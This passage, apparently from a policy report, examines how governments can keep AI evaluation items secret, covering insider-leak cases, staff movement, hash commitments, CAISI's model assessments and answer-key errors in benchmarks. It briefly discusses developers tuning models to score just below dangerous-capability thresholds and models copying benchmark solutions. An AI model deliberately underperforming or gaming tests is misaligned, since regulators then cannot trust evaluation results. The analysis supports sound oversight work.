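A government's secret AI test has much the same legal weakness. It is expensive to make, but the government uses it to regulate and does not sell it, so American prosecutors could have trouble treating a leak as wire fraud. The case for wire fraud might be stronger if a private company owns and licenses the test items. Separate criminal laws protect classified items, such as those in the benchmark under Executive Order 14409, and these laws do not require proof of lost property.

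### The New York Fed and Goldman Sachs

A similar leak occurred in bank supervision in 2014. Rohit Bansal joined Goldman Sachs that July after seven years as a bank examiner at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. Goldman assigned him to advise a bank he had once supervised, although the New York Fed had told him not to work with that bank until early 2015. Financial Advisor reports that Jason Gross, a friend who still worked at the Fed, gave Bansal about 35 confidential documents on about 20 occasions.

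Goldman paid $50 million to settle with New York's regulator. According to CFO, Goldman admitted that it had failed to supervise Bansal and accepted a three-year ban on access to some sensitive regulatory information. In 2016 the Federal Reserve Board imposed a further penalty of $36.3 million. Both men pleaded guilty to misdemeanour theft, and the Federal Reserve permanently barred Bansal from banking (Federal Reserve, 2015). These pleas came before *Blaszczak*, so they are a weak guide to what prosecutors could achieve today.

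Bansal and Holder both obtained documents or lists from friends who still worked at their former employers. Closing a leaver's account therefore removes only part of the risk, because the leaver still knows people with access.

### Moves between AI evaluators and developers

Staff move both into and out of AI testing bodies. The UK AI Security Institute has recruited its approximately 100 employees from intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). Jade Leung, its chief technology officer, previously led governance work at OpenAI (Markson, 2025, *PM picks former OpenAI exec as new AI adviser*). Geoffrey Irving led teams at OpenAI and DeepMind before becoming the institute's research director and later its chief scientist. In *Reflections on AISI*, he announced that he would leave to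 start a nonprofit research organisation but continue to advise the institute. Any evaluator that keeps a former employee as an adviser needs to decide which files that person may still open, even if, as in Irving's case, the person's new organisation is not a developer.

Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the US AI Safety Institute (later CAISI), stepped down in early 2025 and then joined Anthropic, Fortune (2026) reports. METR staff, by contrast, work in Anthropic's offices without changing employer. If they also know secret test items held for a government, they could reveal something about those items in ordinary conversation.

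The British government publishes some officials' moves to new employers. Records from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which includes the AI Security Institute, show that two of the department's senior officials joined Anthropic in 2025. The head of AI engineering started the day after leaving the civil service, and a deputy director for international AI policy started 18 days after leaving. Nothing in the records indicates that either official worked at the institute or had seen test items.

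DSIT approved both moves on condition that the officials neither disclose nor use privileged information from their government work. It also told the policy official to immediately stop taking part in live policy discussions, to avoid dealing with the government for three months and not to lobby it on Anthropic's behalf for a year. The restrictions on contact and lobbying protect the government from undue influence but do little to keep a test secret, which depends on the officials' promise about privileged information. The main American law on former officials, 18 U.S.C. § 207, also mostly restricts them from representing others before the government and generally doesn't stop them from taking the job.

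The British records are also incomplete because DSIT publishes advice only for the senior grades SCS1 and SCS2 and their equivalents. A junior researcher who had written hundreds of test questions could join a developer without appearing in the records.

None of these accounts alleges that anyone gave secret test items to a developer. But they are poor evidence that this has never happened, because they cover jobs and conditions of employment and would not reveal a leak. The FrontierMath case doesn't show whether such leaks have happened either, because OpenAI got its access through a contract.

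### Writers with two clients

A contractor can carry test content from an evaluator to a developer without changing jobs. Few people can write hard questions about virology, and AI developers want the same people to write training examples. Someone who works for both may reuse an idea, or a lightly altered question, without thinking of it as a leak. The developer might never learn where the example came from.

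Scale AI, which developed the DualChem questions with the American institute, also sells data to developers. Such a company can assign the two kinds of work to separate teams, but that achieves little if both teams hire the same freelance chemist. A government should therefore ask about individual question writers as well as how the contractor separates its teams. It could require writers to declare their other clients, and pay them not to write training data on the same subject for a fixed period.

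The custodian can also commission more questions than it needs and keep the final selection secret. Suppose it buys 2,000 questions and uses 500. A writer who contributed 20 will have five in the test on average and won't know which. If all 20 leak, they expose about 1% of the test. At $500 a question, the 1,500 extra questions would cost $750,000, although the custodian could use many of them in later tests.

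### A rough estimate of the risk

Suppose that 40 people can read a test set and that each has a 1% chance of leaking from it in a given year. If these chances are independent, the probability of at least one leak is

1 − 0.99^40 ≈ 33%.

With 10 people, the chance of a leak in a year falls to about 10%. Over five years, the chance is 87% for 40 people and 39% for 10, so a leak is likely enough even in a small group that the custodian needs a plan for it.

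The 1% is only an illustration, and people's chances of leaking are not really independent. At the PCAOB, Sweet's move led to Holder's, and Holder then became Wada's contact at KPMG. If leaks cluster like this, a custodian will have more years without a leak than the formula predicts, but several people may leak in a bad year.

The estimate also omits people who have left. If 10 of the 40 leave each year and the custodian replaces them, 70 people will know the items after three years. If former staff carry the same 1% risk as current staff, the yearly chance of a leak rises to about 50%. Retiring items sooner reduces the number of people who know items still in use.

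### What each control would have caught

The PCAOB could have made Wada's leak much harder by closing his access when it moved him to another firm's inspections. Its database displayed a warning that misuse could lead to civil or criminal penalties, but he leaked the list anyway. *Need-to-know access* means giving people only the items their current work requires. Engineers, for example, can build and repair the test software with dummy questions. But fewer people then see the real questions, so fewer can spot errors in the answer key.

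A custodian can also split the set among teams. If four teams of ten each see a different quarter, the yearly chance that somebody leaks something stays at 33%, but the chance that any particular item leaks falls to about 10%. If the teams leaked independently, all four quarters would leak in the same year about once in 12,000 years. Some person or system still has to assemble the whole test, and needs the strongest protection.

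Custodians can use marker items for individual employees as well as companies, for example by giving each reader a version of a hacking task with a different invented company name. But a leaker who describes the task in their own words can leave the name out, and two readers who compare copies can find the differences.

Someone monitoring the access logs for bulk copying might have caught Sweet, who did this shortly before leaving. Logs are less useful against a person who opens only the files they need for work and remembers the contents. Kaplan's employees reconstructed much of the GRE from memory, and a custodian cannot prevent this by banning phones and removable drives from its reading room. It can at least review which files an employee opened in the weeks before resigning.

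Declaring a conflict of interest does not always prevent leaks. According to the SEC, Holder had already sent Sweet a document when she reported that she was looking for work at KPMG, and she passed on more information afterwards. An evaluator should require staff to report their first serious conversation with a developer, and should cut off their access to live test items the same day. Financial interests are easier to deal with because they leave a record. The UK government had the AI Security Institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, agree to sell his holdings in Anthropic and three other AI companies, but it has no comparable way to remove an employee's hope of a better-paid job.

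A *cooling-off period* bars someone for a time from working for a company they used to examine, or on matters they used to handle. It would have delayed Sweet's arrival at KPMG, but Holder and Wada leaked while they still worked for the PCAOB, and Bansal worked with his old bank despite a restriction. The delay is most useful against remembered knowledge, provided the custodian uses it to replace the items the leaver has seen. Those questions are then out of use by the time the person starts at the developer, though their understanding of the evaluator's methods will last much longer.

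Penalties for the company that receives the leak may be a better deterrent than prison for the leaker. KPMG's penalty remained in place after the criminal convictions were thrown out. A regulator could require developers, as a condition of testing, to report any offer of secret test items, and could treat the use of such items as a failed test. It should also protect employees who report leaks, since the KPMG partner who did so had access to information that the PCAOB lacked.

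### The cost of restricting movement

Strict limits on changing jobs would make it harder to hire people who are already scarce. Staff at the AI Security Institute, apart from senior leaders, earn at most £145,000 a year, according to The Star. Many turned down multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies for what some call a "tour of duty". People who see government work this way expect to leave eventually, and a long ban on working for developers would discourage some of them from joining.

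Refusing to hire from developers would be even worse, since it would have kept out both Leung and Irving. The American institute has had trouble keeping leaders for other reasons. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, reports that the Commerce Department picked Collin Burns, who had worked at Anthropic and OpenAI, to run CAISI and then chose Chris Fall instead. Congressman Ro Khanna (2026) wrote to the commerce secretary that Burns was forced out after four days, and that many people blamed the administration's hostility towards his former employer. Fall resigned after three months.

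A custodian can avoid much of this conflict by restricting who sees live items instead of who may change jobs. Ten people could have full access and accept a cooling-off period on full pay when they leave, while their colleagues could change jobs freely. If three of the ten leave for developers each year and each gets six months' pay at £145,000 a year, the annual cost is about £218,000, or roughly $290,000.

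Replacing a 500-question test at $500 a question would cost $250,000 before anyone checked the new questions. For ordinary questions, a custodian might do just as well to retire everything a leaver has seen instead of paying for leave, which also guards against a dishonest leaver. Items based on unpublished software flaws cost far more to replace. One tester quoted in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) said a single such flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000. Six months' leave for one person costs about as much as the most expensive of these flaws, so if that person knows ten of them, paying for the leave is much cheaper than replacing the items.

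## What a regulator can publish without giving the test away

Limiting who can read a test set reduces the risk of leaks, but it also leaves fewer people able to judge whether the test is any good. A regulator can partly make up for this by publishing everything about the test except its questions. In *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, Truong, Wang and colleagues divide a test into content and design. Content is the questions, the answer key, the rule for matching replies to the key, and the formula that turns the results into one score. Design is the ability the testers want to measure, called the *construct*, and the evidence that the scores reflect it. They argue for private content and public design, and compare five existing tests with this ideal.

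| Test | Kept secret | Published | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAT | Live questions | Specifications; studies of how well scores predict college grades | Relies on candidates remembering little |
| NIST's face recognition tests | The test images, often even afterwards | Protocols, error rates, rankings, analyses of demographic bias | Outsiders see little of the specific tasks |
| SEAL, Scale AI's leaderboards | Datasets written by experts | Broad categories and general methods | Scale also sells training data to developers |
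| HELM, from Stanford | Almost nothing, except some medical items | Prompts, replies, scoring code and known limitations | Developers can train on it |
| Chatbot Arena | New prompts, until users send them | Ranking formula and logs | Companies can tune models to the formula |

NIST's face recognition tests are the closest example for a regulator to follow. Companies submit their algorithms, and NIST runs them on images the companies have never seen. NIST has reported demographic bias in the algorithms without releasing the images. But a company that submits an algorithm gives up some control over it, which developers of closed language models rarely do.

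Truong and colleagues are inconsistent about whether scoring rules should be public. They count these rules as content, and conclude from Chatbot Arena that the formula for combining results should be private too, but elsewhere they want testers to publish scoring criteria and explain how they derive the scores. A developer that fails a test needs to know the general rule, for example that all items count equally and the pass mark is 60%. Knowing this doesn't help it answer any question, so a regulator can usually publish the rule and keep the rubric for each item secret.

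### When secrecy discourages gaming

Truong and colleagues use models from economics to argue for keeping test content private. In these models, an evaluator sets a test and a developer then decides how to respond. Using one of them, Braverman and Garg (2020) found that some randomness is necessary to get the best balance between accurate results and the effort that candidates waste on influencing them. For an AI test, this could mean drawing new items each time, so the same model might get a slightly different score on a second attempt. But Braverman and Garg thought relying on a secret scoring method was impractical, because some information would leak over time.

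Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018) studied an evaluator that hides how much each part of a test counts. Suppose a developer has ten weeks to improve its safeguards, and a week of work adds either 1.2 points to its cyber grade or 1 point to its biology grade. If the two grades count equally, ten weeks on cyber earn 6 points overall and an even split earns 5.5, so the developer neglects biology. Now suppose the authority says that one grade will count for 80% and the other for 20%, but doesn't say which. Working only on cyber earns either 9.6 or 2.4 points, while an even split earns 5.8 or 5.2. The averages are still 6 and 5.5, but a developer that fears a very bad result will choose the even split.

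This depends on the developer disliking risk and knowing better than the authority which grade is easier to raise. A large company that can withstand a failed test may take the risk. Truong and colleagues also cite two studies in which secrecy did harm. Bechavod and colleagues (2022) showed that candidates can pool their results to work out a hidden rule, which disadvantages anyone outside the group. Ghalme and colleagues (2021) found that hiding a rule can make an evaluator's decisions less accurate when the evaluator doesn't know what candidates believe the rule is.

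Secrecy is also counterproductive when developers would respond to a test by making real improvements. If a developer learns that a regulator tests whether models help people steal passwords, and makes its model refuse all such requests, the regulator has got what it wanted. The case for hiding test items is therefore stronger than the case for hiding the subjects they cover. Hiding the subjects too may stop some developers from tuning their models to the test, but it will also leave others unaware of dangers they could have fixed.

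A rule can also be secret because the authority has not chosen it yet. Truong and colleagues cite Bernheim and Whinston (1998), who show that leaving part of a contract open can sometimes be beneficial. In a safety test, however, leaving the threshold undecided would let officials set it after seeing the scores. A regulator with good reason to hide its threshold should still fix it beforehand, in a form that others can check later.

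### What to release at each stage

| Stage | Usually safe to publish | Better kept secret |
|---|---|---|
| Before testing | Construct, number of items in each broad subject, format, general scoring rule, examples written for publication | Live items, answer keys, item rubrics |
| After a test | Model version, settings, total score with its uncertainty, human baseline, scorer's error rates | Results for each item, full transcripts |
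| While the set is in use | Number of tests per company, suspected leaks, number of items withdrawn | Which items are in reserve or serve as markers |
| After retirement | Harmless items with their keys and rubrics | Hazardous items, and any that share a template with live ones |

The threshold is the hardest item to place in this table. A company needs to know the threshold to plan a release, but if the test measures dangerous capabilities, the company can use that knowledge to train its model to score just below it. The authority could publish the threshold and use other checks to detect deliberate underperformance, or reveal it after the test. If the authority waits, it should be able to prove that it has not changed the threshold.

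A regulator can publish sample items with little risk if they are written for that purpose and never used for scoring. They should resemble the real items in format and difficulty without sharing their templates. Scores by subject need more care because they reveal more than a total score. The total score on a 500-item test carries about 9 bits of information, while separate scores for ten subjects of 50 items each carry up to 57 bits in all. That is far too little to reconstruct the answer key, but a developer can use the scores to choose which subjects to train on.

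A regulator can publish its scorer's error rate without revealing any questions. Suppose a scorer wrongly rejects 5% of correct answers and accepts no wrong ones. A model that answers 62% of the items correctly would then score about 59% and miss a pass mark of 60%. A reader who knows the error rate can see that this result is doubtful. The AI Security Institute disclosed this kind of information when it reported how often its grading model agreed with human graders.

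### How a commitment works

A *commitment* is a published cryptographic hash that fixes a secret document so that others can later detect changes to it. Cruz and Aji's proposed exam for language models would use one. For a regulator's test, it could work as follows:

1. The custodian puts the items, answer keys, scoring rules and threshold into one file, *x*.
2. It generates a long random number, *s*, called a salt, and keeps it secret.
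3. It computes *c* = *H*(*s* ‖ *x*), where *H* is a standard hash function such as SHA-256 and ‖ means that it joins the two.
4. It publishes *c* with the date, somewhere it cannot edit later, such as an official gazette.
5. It runs the test.
6. After retiring the items, it publishes *x* and *s*.
7. Anyone can compute the hash again. If it matches *c*, the file is the one the custodian fixed before the test.

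SHA-256 produces a 256-bit hash, and the best known general way to find two files with the same hash takes about 2^128 attempts, far more than any computer can make. The salt prevents people from guessing what was hashed. If the custodian hashed a threshold without one, anybody could hash every whole percentage from 0 to 100 and see which matched.

With a single hash of the whole file, the custodian has to reveal the whole file at once. To release items separately, it can build a Merkle tree by hashing each item with its own salt, then repeatedly combining the hashes in pairs until one remains. The custodian publishes only that final hash at first. To prove later that one item belonged to a set of 512, it releases the item, its salt and nine other hashes. This lets it publish retired chemistry questions while keeping the rest in use and the hazardous ones permanently secret.

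A commitment does not show that the questions were fair, or that nobody leaked them. The custodian could also commit to several sets and later reveal only the one that suited it, so it should number its commitments and account for all of them. It could also commit to one set but use another, which a developer could check after publication if it had kept hashes of the prompts it received, instead of their text. If the test runs in a secure enclave, the enclave's signed report could include the hash of the test file.

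Commitments can also partly address Wohnig and colleagues' objection that a curator can pick tasks that favour one model. The custodian first commits to its whole pool, then draws the test using a random number it doesn't control, such as the result of a later public lottery. This prevents the custodian from choosing tasks from the pool after seeing how models performed, though the pool itself could still be biased.

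### DeepSeek V4 and PortBench

CAISI (2026), published in May, evaluated V4 Pro, an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The result depended heavily on tasks outsiders could not see. By DeepSeek's own figures, V4 was about as capable as American models released two months earlier, but CAISI put it about eight months behind. V4 trailed OpenAI's GPT-5.5 by 7 percentage points on SWE-bench Verified, a public test of software repair, and by 34 on PortBench, a private test that CAISI wrote.

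| Test | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 74% | 81% | 79% | 73% |
| PortBench | 44% | 78% | 60% | 41% |

In PortBench, a model is given a working command-line tool and has to rewrite it in another programming language. The table doesn't establish that DeepSeek had trained on the public test, because GPT-5.4 mini, an American model, drops 32 points from the public test to the private one, compared with 30 for DeepSeek's V4. PortBench may simply be better at separating the strongest models from the rest.

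CAISI's other results also suggest that the size of the gap depends at least partly on how close the models' scores are to the maximum, and not only on whether the test is secret. V4 trailed GPT-5.5 by 39 points on a set of hacking challenges from a university's training platform, although CAISI estimated V4's score from part of the set. On three mathematics tests, where all the models scored 90% or more, the gap was at most 3 points.

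Because PortBench is private, outsiders can't check its answer key, look for tasks that favour one company's style of coding, or examine V4's failures. CAISI is also an American agency that found American models to be ahead. It has partly addressed these concerns by reproducing DeepSeek's own GPQA score to rule out errors in its set-up, and by promising a detailed description of PortBench. It also says it chose its benchmarks in advance and not on the basis of results. That claim would be more convincing if CAISI had published a dated list or a hash before the test.

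Some of the missing information is about the test's design, and CAISI could release it without revealing any tasks. CAISI reports accuracy as the percentage of tasks solved, but says PortBench has continuous scoring, which suggests partial credit. Its method for combining benchmarks treats every answer as right or wrong. Readers need to know how CAISI converted the continuous scores to right or wrong, and how many tasks there were.

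CAISI ran V4 on rented processors, so DeepSeek did not receive the tasks. If CAISI tested the closed American models through their developers' interfaces, as evaluators normally do, those developers received the tasks and could have an advantage over DeepSeek on a later run of PortBench. CAISI could address this by publishing which companies have received them.

### Did CAISI stop publishing?

Soon after the DeepSeek report, the White House began to restrict what CAISI published. The Commerce Department had announced on 5 May that Google, xAI and Microsoft would submit new models for testing. Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* reported that the announcement was gone by 11 May. In June, officials including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments while the government carried out Executive Order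 14409, according to unnamed sources in a Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. The centre continued to test models internally.

If there was such an instruction, CAISI still published some results. On 23 July, it and its British counterpart, UK AISI, released *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), on a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. In the simulated attack "The Last Ones", Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American models, and completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The assessment also used a public benchmark of 41 tasks, so outsiders can repeat part of the work.

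This report does not rule out a narrower halt, such as one with exceptions for foreign models or work with an ally. Members of Congress asked in August why the centre had stopped releasing its reports. In November, the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* still described the centre as no longer publishing its research, although Scale AI has published results from a chemistry test the two ran jointly. According to two former officials, the White House had also asked staff to report to it informally. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relays an October report that three senior officials would move to the White House.

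Critics told the Associated Press that officials might change or tone down findings to suit the industry. Others thought closeness to the president could bring the centre more money. The centre's budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. If the centre published its methods before testing and its results on a fixed schedule, outsiders would at least notice when a result was missing.

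### The unpublished White House framework

The administration has withheld the design of its framework for reviewing models under the order, as well as the tests. It showed the framework to a selected group of technology companies in August. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that smaller and open-source developers were mostly left out. This is nearly the reverse of what Truong and colleagues recommend. The companies with the most to gain from gaming the review have seen its rules, but independent researchers have not.

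More than 25 organisations from the left and right, led by Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for Democracy and Technology, wrote to the White House asking it to publish the framework. The Center's Tim Harper told CBS News that the public has a right to know how the government interprets the law. The libertarian Cato Institute argues that evaluations are meant to give people a second opinion on a company's safety claims, and that hidden ones can't do this. It accepts secrecy for details that could help someone carry out a cyberattack, but sees no reason to hide the definition of a covered model or the criteria for judging one. It also warns that secrecy invites suspicion of favouritism whether a model passes or fails.

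The White House replied that tests related to national security may contain classified information. A spokesperson quoted in TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* added that being unclassified doesn't mean "we are going to broadcast them to everyone". Semafor's columnist suggested that the government has little to hide yet, because nobody knows how to certify a model as safe. These arguments justify keeping attack tasks secret, and perhaps the exact threshold, but they are a much weaker defence for hiding who decides, on what legal basis, and how a company can respond.

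The nonprofit Protect Democracy requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August and sued four agencies on 1 September. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) sets out the group's case that the executive is choosing which companies can release products, without oversight from Congress. The government calls the scheme voluntary. The two sides reached an agreement in September and Protect Democracy narrowed its request, but the government then declined to produce the key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

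In a letter of 30 October, the government withheld all 30 records it had found, 60 pages in total. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) summarises the accompanying index. One record is the framework, a seven-page document dated 31 July. Another is a seven-page draft executive order, which the government cites as the record on its legal authority. The remaining 28 records, 46 pages in all, are messages to AI companies about which trusted partners may have early access to a model. The government cited national security as one reason for withholding the framework and the messages, and commercial confidentiality as another for the messages.

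Judging by these descriptions, none of the records is a test item. The partner lists come from companies' confidential customer lists, so there may be a good reason to withhold names, but not to protect a test. The seven-page framework could contain a threshold or a description of methods. Officials could black those out, but they maintained that they could not separate any part for release. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on these grounds in the documents it reviewed up to early November.

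Since then the administration has made more progress on its voluntary accord with AI companies than on the framework. After a meeting on 3 December, the White House said the companies had agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the year (CNA, *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, 2026). They also aim to have a board committee review their compliance by 31 January 2027. The announced milestones do not include publishing the government's criteria or the auditors' findings.

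### Used exam papers and bank stress tests

A New York law passed in 1979 addressed a similar argument about admission tests. From 1980, it required testing organisations to file used questions and answers with the state, and to give candidates, on request, the questions, the correct answers and their own answer sheets. The organisations objected that they would have to write many more questions because they could not safely reuse published ones. The owner of the medical school admission test sued, partly over copyright, and in 1980 a federal judge stopped the state from enforcing the disclosure rules against it while the case continued.

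The SAT continued after New York passed a law requiring disclosure of test questions. For decades the College Board gave candidates the questions from some sittings and kept others for reuse, and people who studied the released papers found mistakes in the answer keys. An AI regulator could likewise publish some sets of harmless items after use and keep others secret, but the New York example doesn't show how to handle hazardous questions. The regulator should obtain the right to publish when it commissions the items, or a contractor could later use copyright to prevent publication.

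The Federal Reserve has faced the question of whether to publish the scoring method for its stress tests. Each year it uses its own models to estimate how much the largest American banks would lose in a hypothetical recession. The results help determine how much capital each bank must hold. The Fed published the recession scenarios and described its models but withheld important details. It feared that banks would choose assets that looked safe in the models but weren't, and that many banks would then hold the same ones.

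Banking groups sued the Fed in December 2024, arguing that it could not set capital requirements using stress-test models the public had no chance to comment on. The Fed had said the day before that it would consider disclosing the models, and in October 2025 it proposed to publish them and invite comments on both the models and the test scenarios. Governor Michael Barr voted against the proposal because he was concerned that it would weaken the tests. In February 2026 the Fed decided to leave the banks' stress-test capital requirements unchanged until 2027 so it could take the comments into account.

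The Fed had a better reason to hide its models than an AI regulator has to hide its general scoring rule. A bank knows its own assets, so if it had the full model, it could calculate its result in advance and change its assets to improve that result. A developer that knows the scoring rule still doesn't have the test questions. But the banks' complaint about secrecy became stronger because the results had binding financial consequences, and developers would have a similar complaint if a secret test could delay a release.

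## Errors in secret tests and ways to recheck a result

A developer that fails a secret test may have good reason to dispute the result, even if nobody leaked the questions and officials treated every company alike. The answer key may be wrong, and few people can check it because the test is secret.

### What auditors have found in well-known tests

FrontierMath resembles a regulator's test because almost all of its problems are private. Experts had checked the problems, but Epoch AI still had to release a corrected version on 12 June 2026. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026), it corrected 123 problems and removed 5 in the three easier tiers, and corrected 12 and removed 7 in Tier 4. In total, the changes affected 147 of the original 350 problems, or 42%.

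Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reports that AI models had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the benchmark's problems by 11 May. Epoch then had people review the set. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) calls the errors small but critical. Every model's score rose after the correction, while the ranking stayed much the same. Errors like these affect pass-or-fail results more than rankings, because they lower everyone's score while the pass mark stays the same. Epoch was auditing its own product, so it had little reason to exaggerate the errors. OpenAI had paid for the benchmark, but the corrections raised its competitors' scores too.

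OpenAI has audited two public tests of software repair, in which a model's code must pass automatic checks. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 of that benchmark's 500 tasks, all of which OpenAI's o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team verified any fault they reported. They found serious faults in at least 59.4% of the 138 tasks, or about 82. In 35.5% of the 138, the checks required details missing from the task description, such as the name of a function, and so rejected working code. In 18.8%, the checks tested features that the description did not mention.

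The 59.4% comes from tasks that OpenAI chose because models often failed them, and overly strict checks are most likely to turn up in such tasks, so it can't be taken as the error rate for the whole benchmark. If the other 362 tasks were all sound, the rate for the whole benchmark would be 16.4%. A model that had never seen the solutions could then score at most 83.6%, assuming the faulty tasks are impossible for such a model. The best score at the time was 80.9%.

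GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, its reasoning contained facts from the program's release history, including a detail that the checks required but the task description left out. A faulty item can therefore fail a model that correctly follows the description, while passing one that has seen the answer.

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement and later audited it too. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. AI agents investigated these, and a researcher then judged 200 of them broken (27.4% of the benchmark). Software engineers also reviewed the flagged tasks, five engineers to each task, and judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark was broken and withdrew its recommendation. Nobody reviewed the 445 tasks that the filter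 had passed, so some of those may also have faults.

Some of these faults help the developer. The best models passed 80.3% of the tasks, or 587. If 200 tasks are broken, only 531 are sound, so a model with that score must have passed at least 56 broken ones. Lenient checks are one explanation. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a LessWrong post published the day after OpenAI recommended the benchmark, describes an audit of 100 random tasks. In many of them, the checks barely covered the required feature, though in another task they would have failed a correct program. Another explanation is copying. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the test because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

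OpenAI has an interest in these findings because the tests score its models, and slow progress looks better if the test is at fault. But it had also helped create SWE-bench Verified, with three experts reviewing each task, so the audits exposed its own mistakes.

Other developers have reported similar problems. In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked the 2,500 questions of Humanity's Last Exam for Alibaba, which builds the Qwen models. They accepted 668 questions unchanged, repaired 1,143 and could not settle the remaining 689. Eight models scored 7 to 10 points higher on average after the corrections.

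Corrections can also change a ranking when the scores are close. Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, write that DeepSeek-R1 moved from third-last to second place on GSM8K after researchers dealt with the roughly 5% of questions that were invalid.

None of these figures is an error rate for a government's test set, but a regulator that has not audited its own items should not assume they contain far fewer errors.

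### A failed test that three wrong keys would reverse

Suppose a model has to answer 90% of 200 items correctly and gets 177, or 88.5%. It needed 180. With 200 items, the score has a standard error of

√(0.885 × 0.115 / 200) ≈ 2.3 percentage points.

The 95% confidence interval for a score of 177 out of 200 (88.5%) runs from about 84% to 93%. A model that really solves 90% of such questions would get 177 or fewer right in slightly more than a quarter of tests. The regulator would need about 1,740 items to show with 95% confidence that a score of 88.5% reflects an ability below 90%.

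Now suppose that three of the 23 items the model failed have wrong answer keys and that the model answered them correctly. With the keys corrected, the model scores 180 and passes. Three wrong keys in 200 items is an error rate of 1.5%.

The result can also depend on how the regulator corrects the errors. If it drops the three items instead of correcting their answer keys, the score is 177 out of 197, or 89.8%, and the model still fails. The regulator should therefore choose a correction method before the test.

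Unlike chance, wrong keys mostly lower scores, just as an overly strict scorer does. If a share *e* of the items has wrong keys, and a model that solves a share *p* of the questions never happens to match a wrong key, its score is

*s* = (1 − *e*)*p*.

If 2% of the answers in the key are wrong, a model has to solve 91.8% of the questions to reach a pass mark of 90%, and if 10% are wrong, it has to solve all of them.

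On a test of dangerous capabilities, wrong answer keys make a model look safer than it is. Its developer has no reason to dispute that result, so a regulator that rechecks only disputed results would miss these errors.

### What each kind of recheck can find

A regulator can recheck a result in several ways without giving the developer the questions.

| Method | Can find | Cannot find |
|---|---|---|
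| Second run on the same items | Random variation in the model's answers, crashes | Wrong keys, unclear questions |
| Retest on fresh items | An unlucky draw, the effect of a leak | Mistakes the writers make in every set |
| Rescoring by an independent referee | Wrong keys, a faulty scorer | What the model would have answered to a corrected question |
| Item review before use | Wrong keys, unclear questions, checks that are too strict | Faults in running the test |
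| Transcripts with the questions removed | Cut-off replies, broken tools, answers rejected for their format | Most wrong keys |
| Margin around the threshold | Scores that chance could reverse | Any particular fault |

A second run uses the fewest resources of these options, but if the model is closed, it sends every test item to the developer's server again. The regulator should average the two scores, because taking the better one would favour the developer.

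Transcripts are useful because developers know how their own models fail. Truong and colleagues found a GSM8K question on which the grading program accepted "$7" but rejected "$7.00", and a developer could spot that error without seeing the question. But replies often repeat parts of the question, so the custodian has to cut those parts too. Marks also reveal part of the answer key, since a reply marked correct contains the answer. The custodian could release only replies that appear to have failed for technical reasons.

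To set the margin, the regulator can calculate how far chance is likely to move a score. A model that solves exactly 90% of such questions will score between 172 and 188 in about 95% of tests. The regulator could fail models that score 171 or below, pass those that score 189 or above, and recheck anything in between, including the 177 in the example. This margin does not protect developers against errors in the answer key. If 10% of the answers in the key were wrong, a model that solves 94% of the questions would score about 169 and fail without a recheck.

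### Reviewing items before use

Expert review reduces errors but does not eliminate them, as SWE-bench Verified and FrontierMath both show. Reviewers can also introduce errors. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) describes an expert who accidentally replaced a right answer with a wrong one while correcting a popular test.

Reviewers can use statistics to find items that may be faulty. Stronger models are more likely than weaker ones to match an item's key if the item is sound, but this pattern often reverses if the key is wrong. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, used this pattern to look for wrong keys in seven tests, based on the answers of 114 models. Of the 200 items they ranked as most suspicious, 95% were judged to have wrong keys, although most of the verdicts came from an AI model that combined several other models'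 judgements, not from human experts. Truong and colleagues had people check the 50 most suspicious questions in each of nine tests, and in the best case 84% had real faults.

A custodian can use these methods without exposing the test items if it runs open-weight models on its own hardware. Truong and colleagues recommend using 60 to 80 models from at least ten organisations, which is a lot of work but possible. The methods fail on items that every model gets wrong, because those items don't separate strong models from weak ones. Those are often the hardest questions in the set, and experts also find them the hardest to check.

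Land and Bikel's results also suggest a way to detect leaks. One model, Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B, agreed with the wrong labels 78% of the time, compared with 38% for similar models. They say the cause may be accidental contamination or excessive tuning to the benchmark. If a model gives the same wrong answer as a secret key, and no ordinary mistake leads to that answer, the custodian has reason to suspect that the key has leaked.

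### How an independent referee would work

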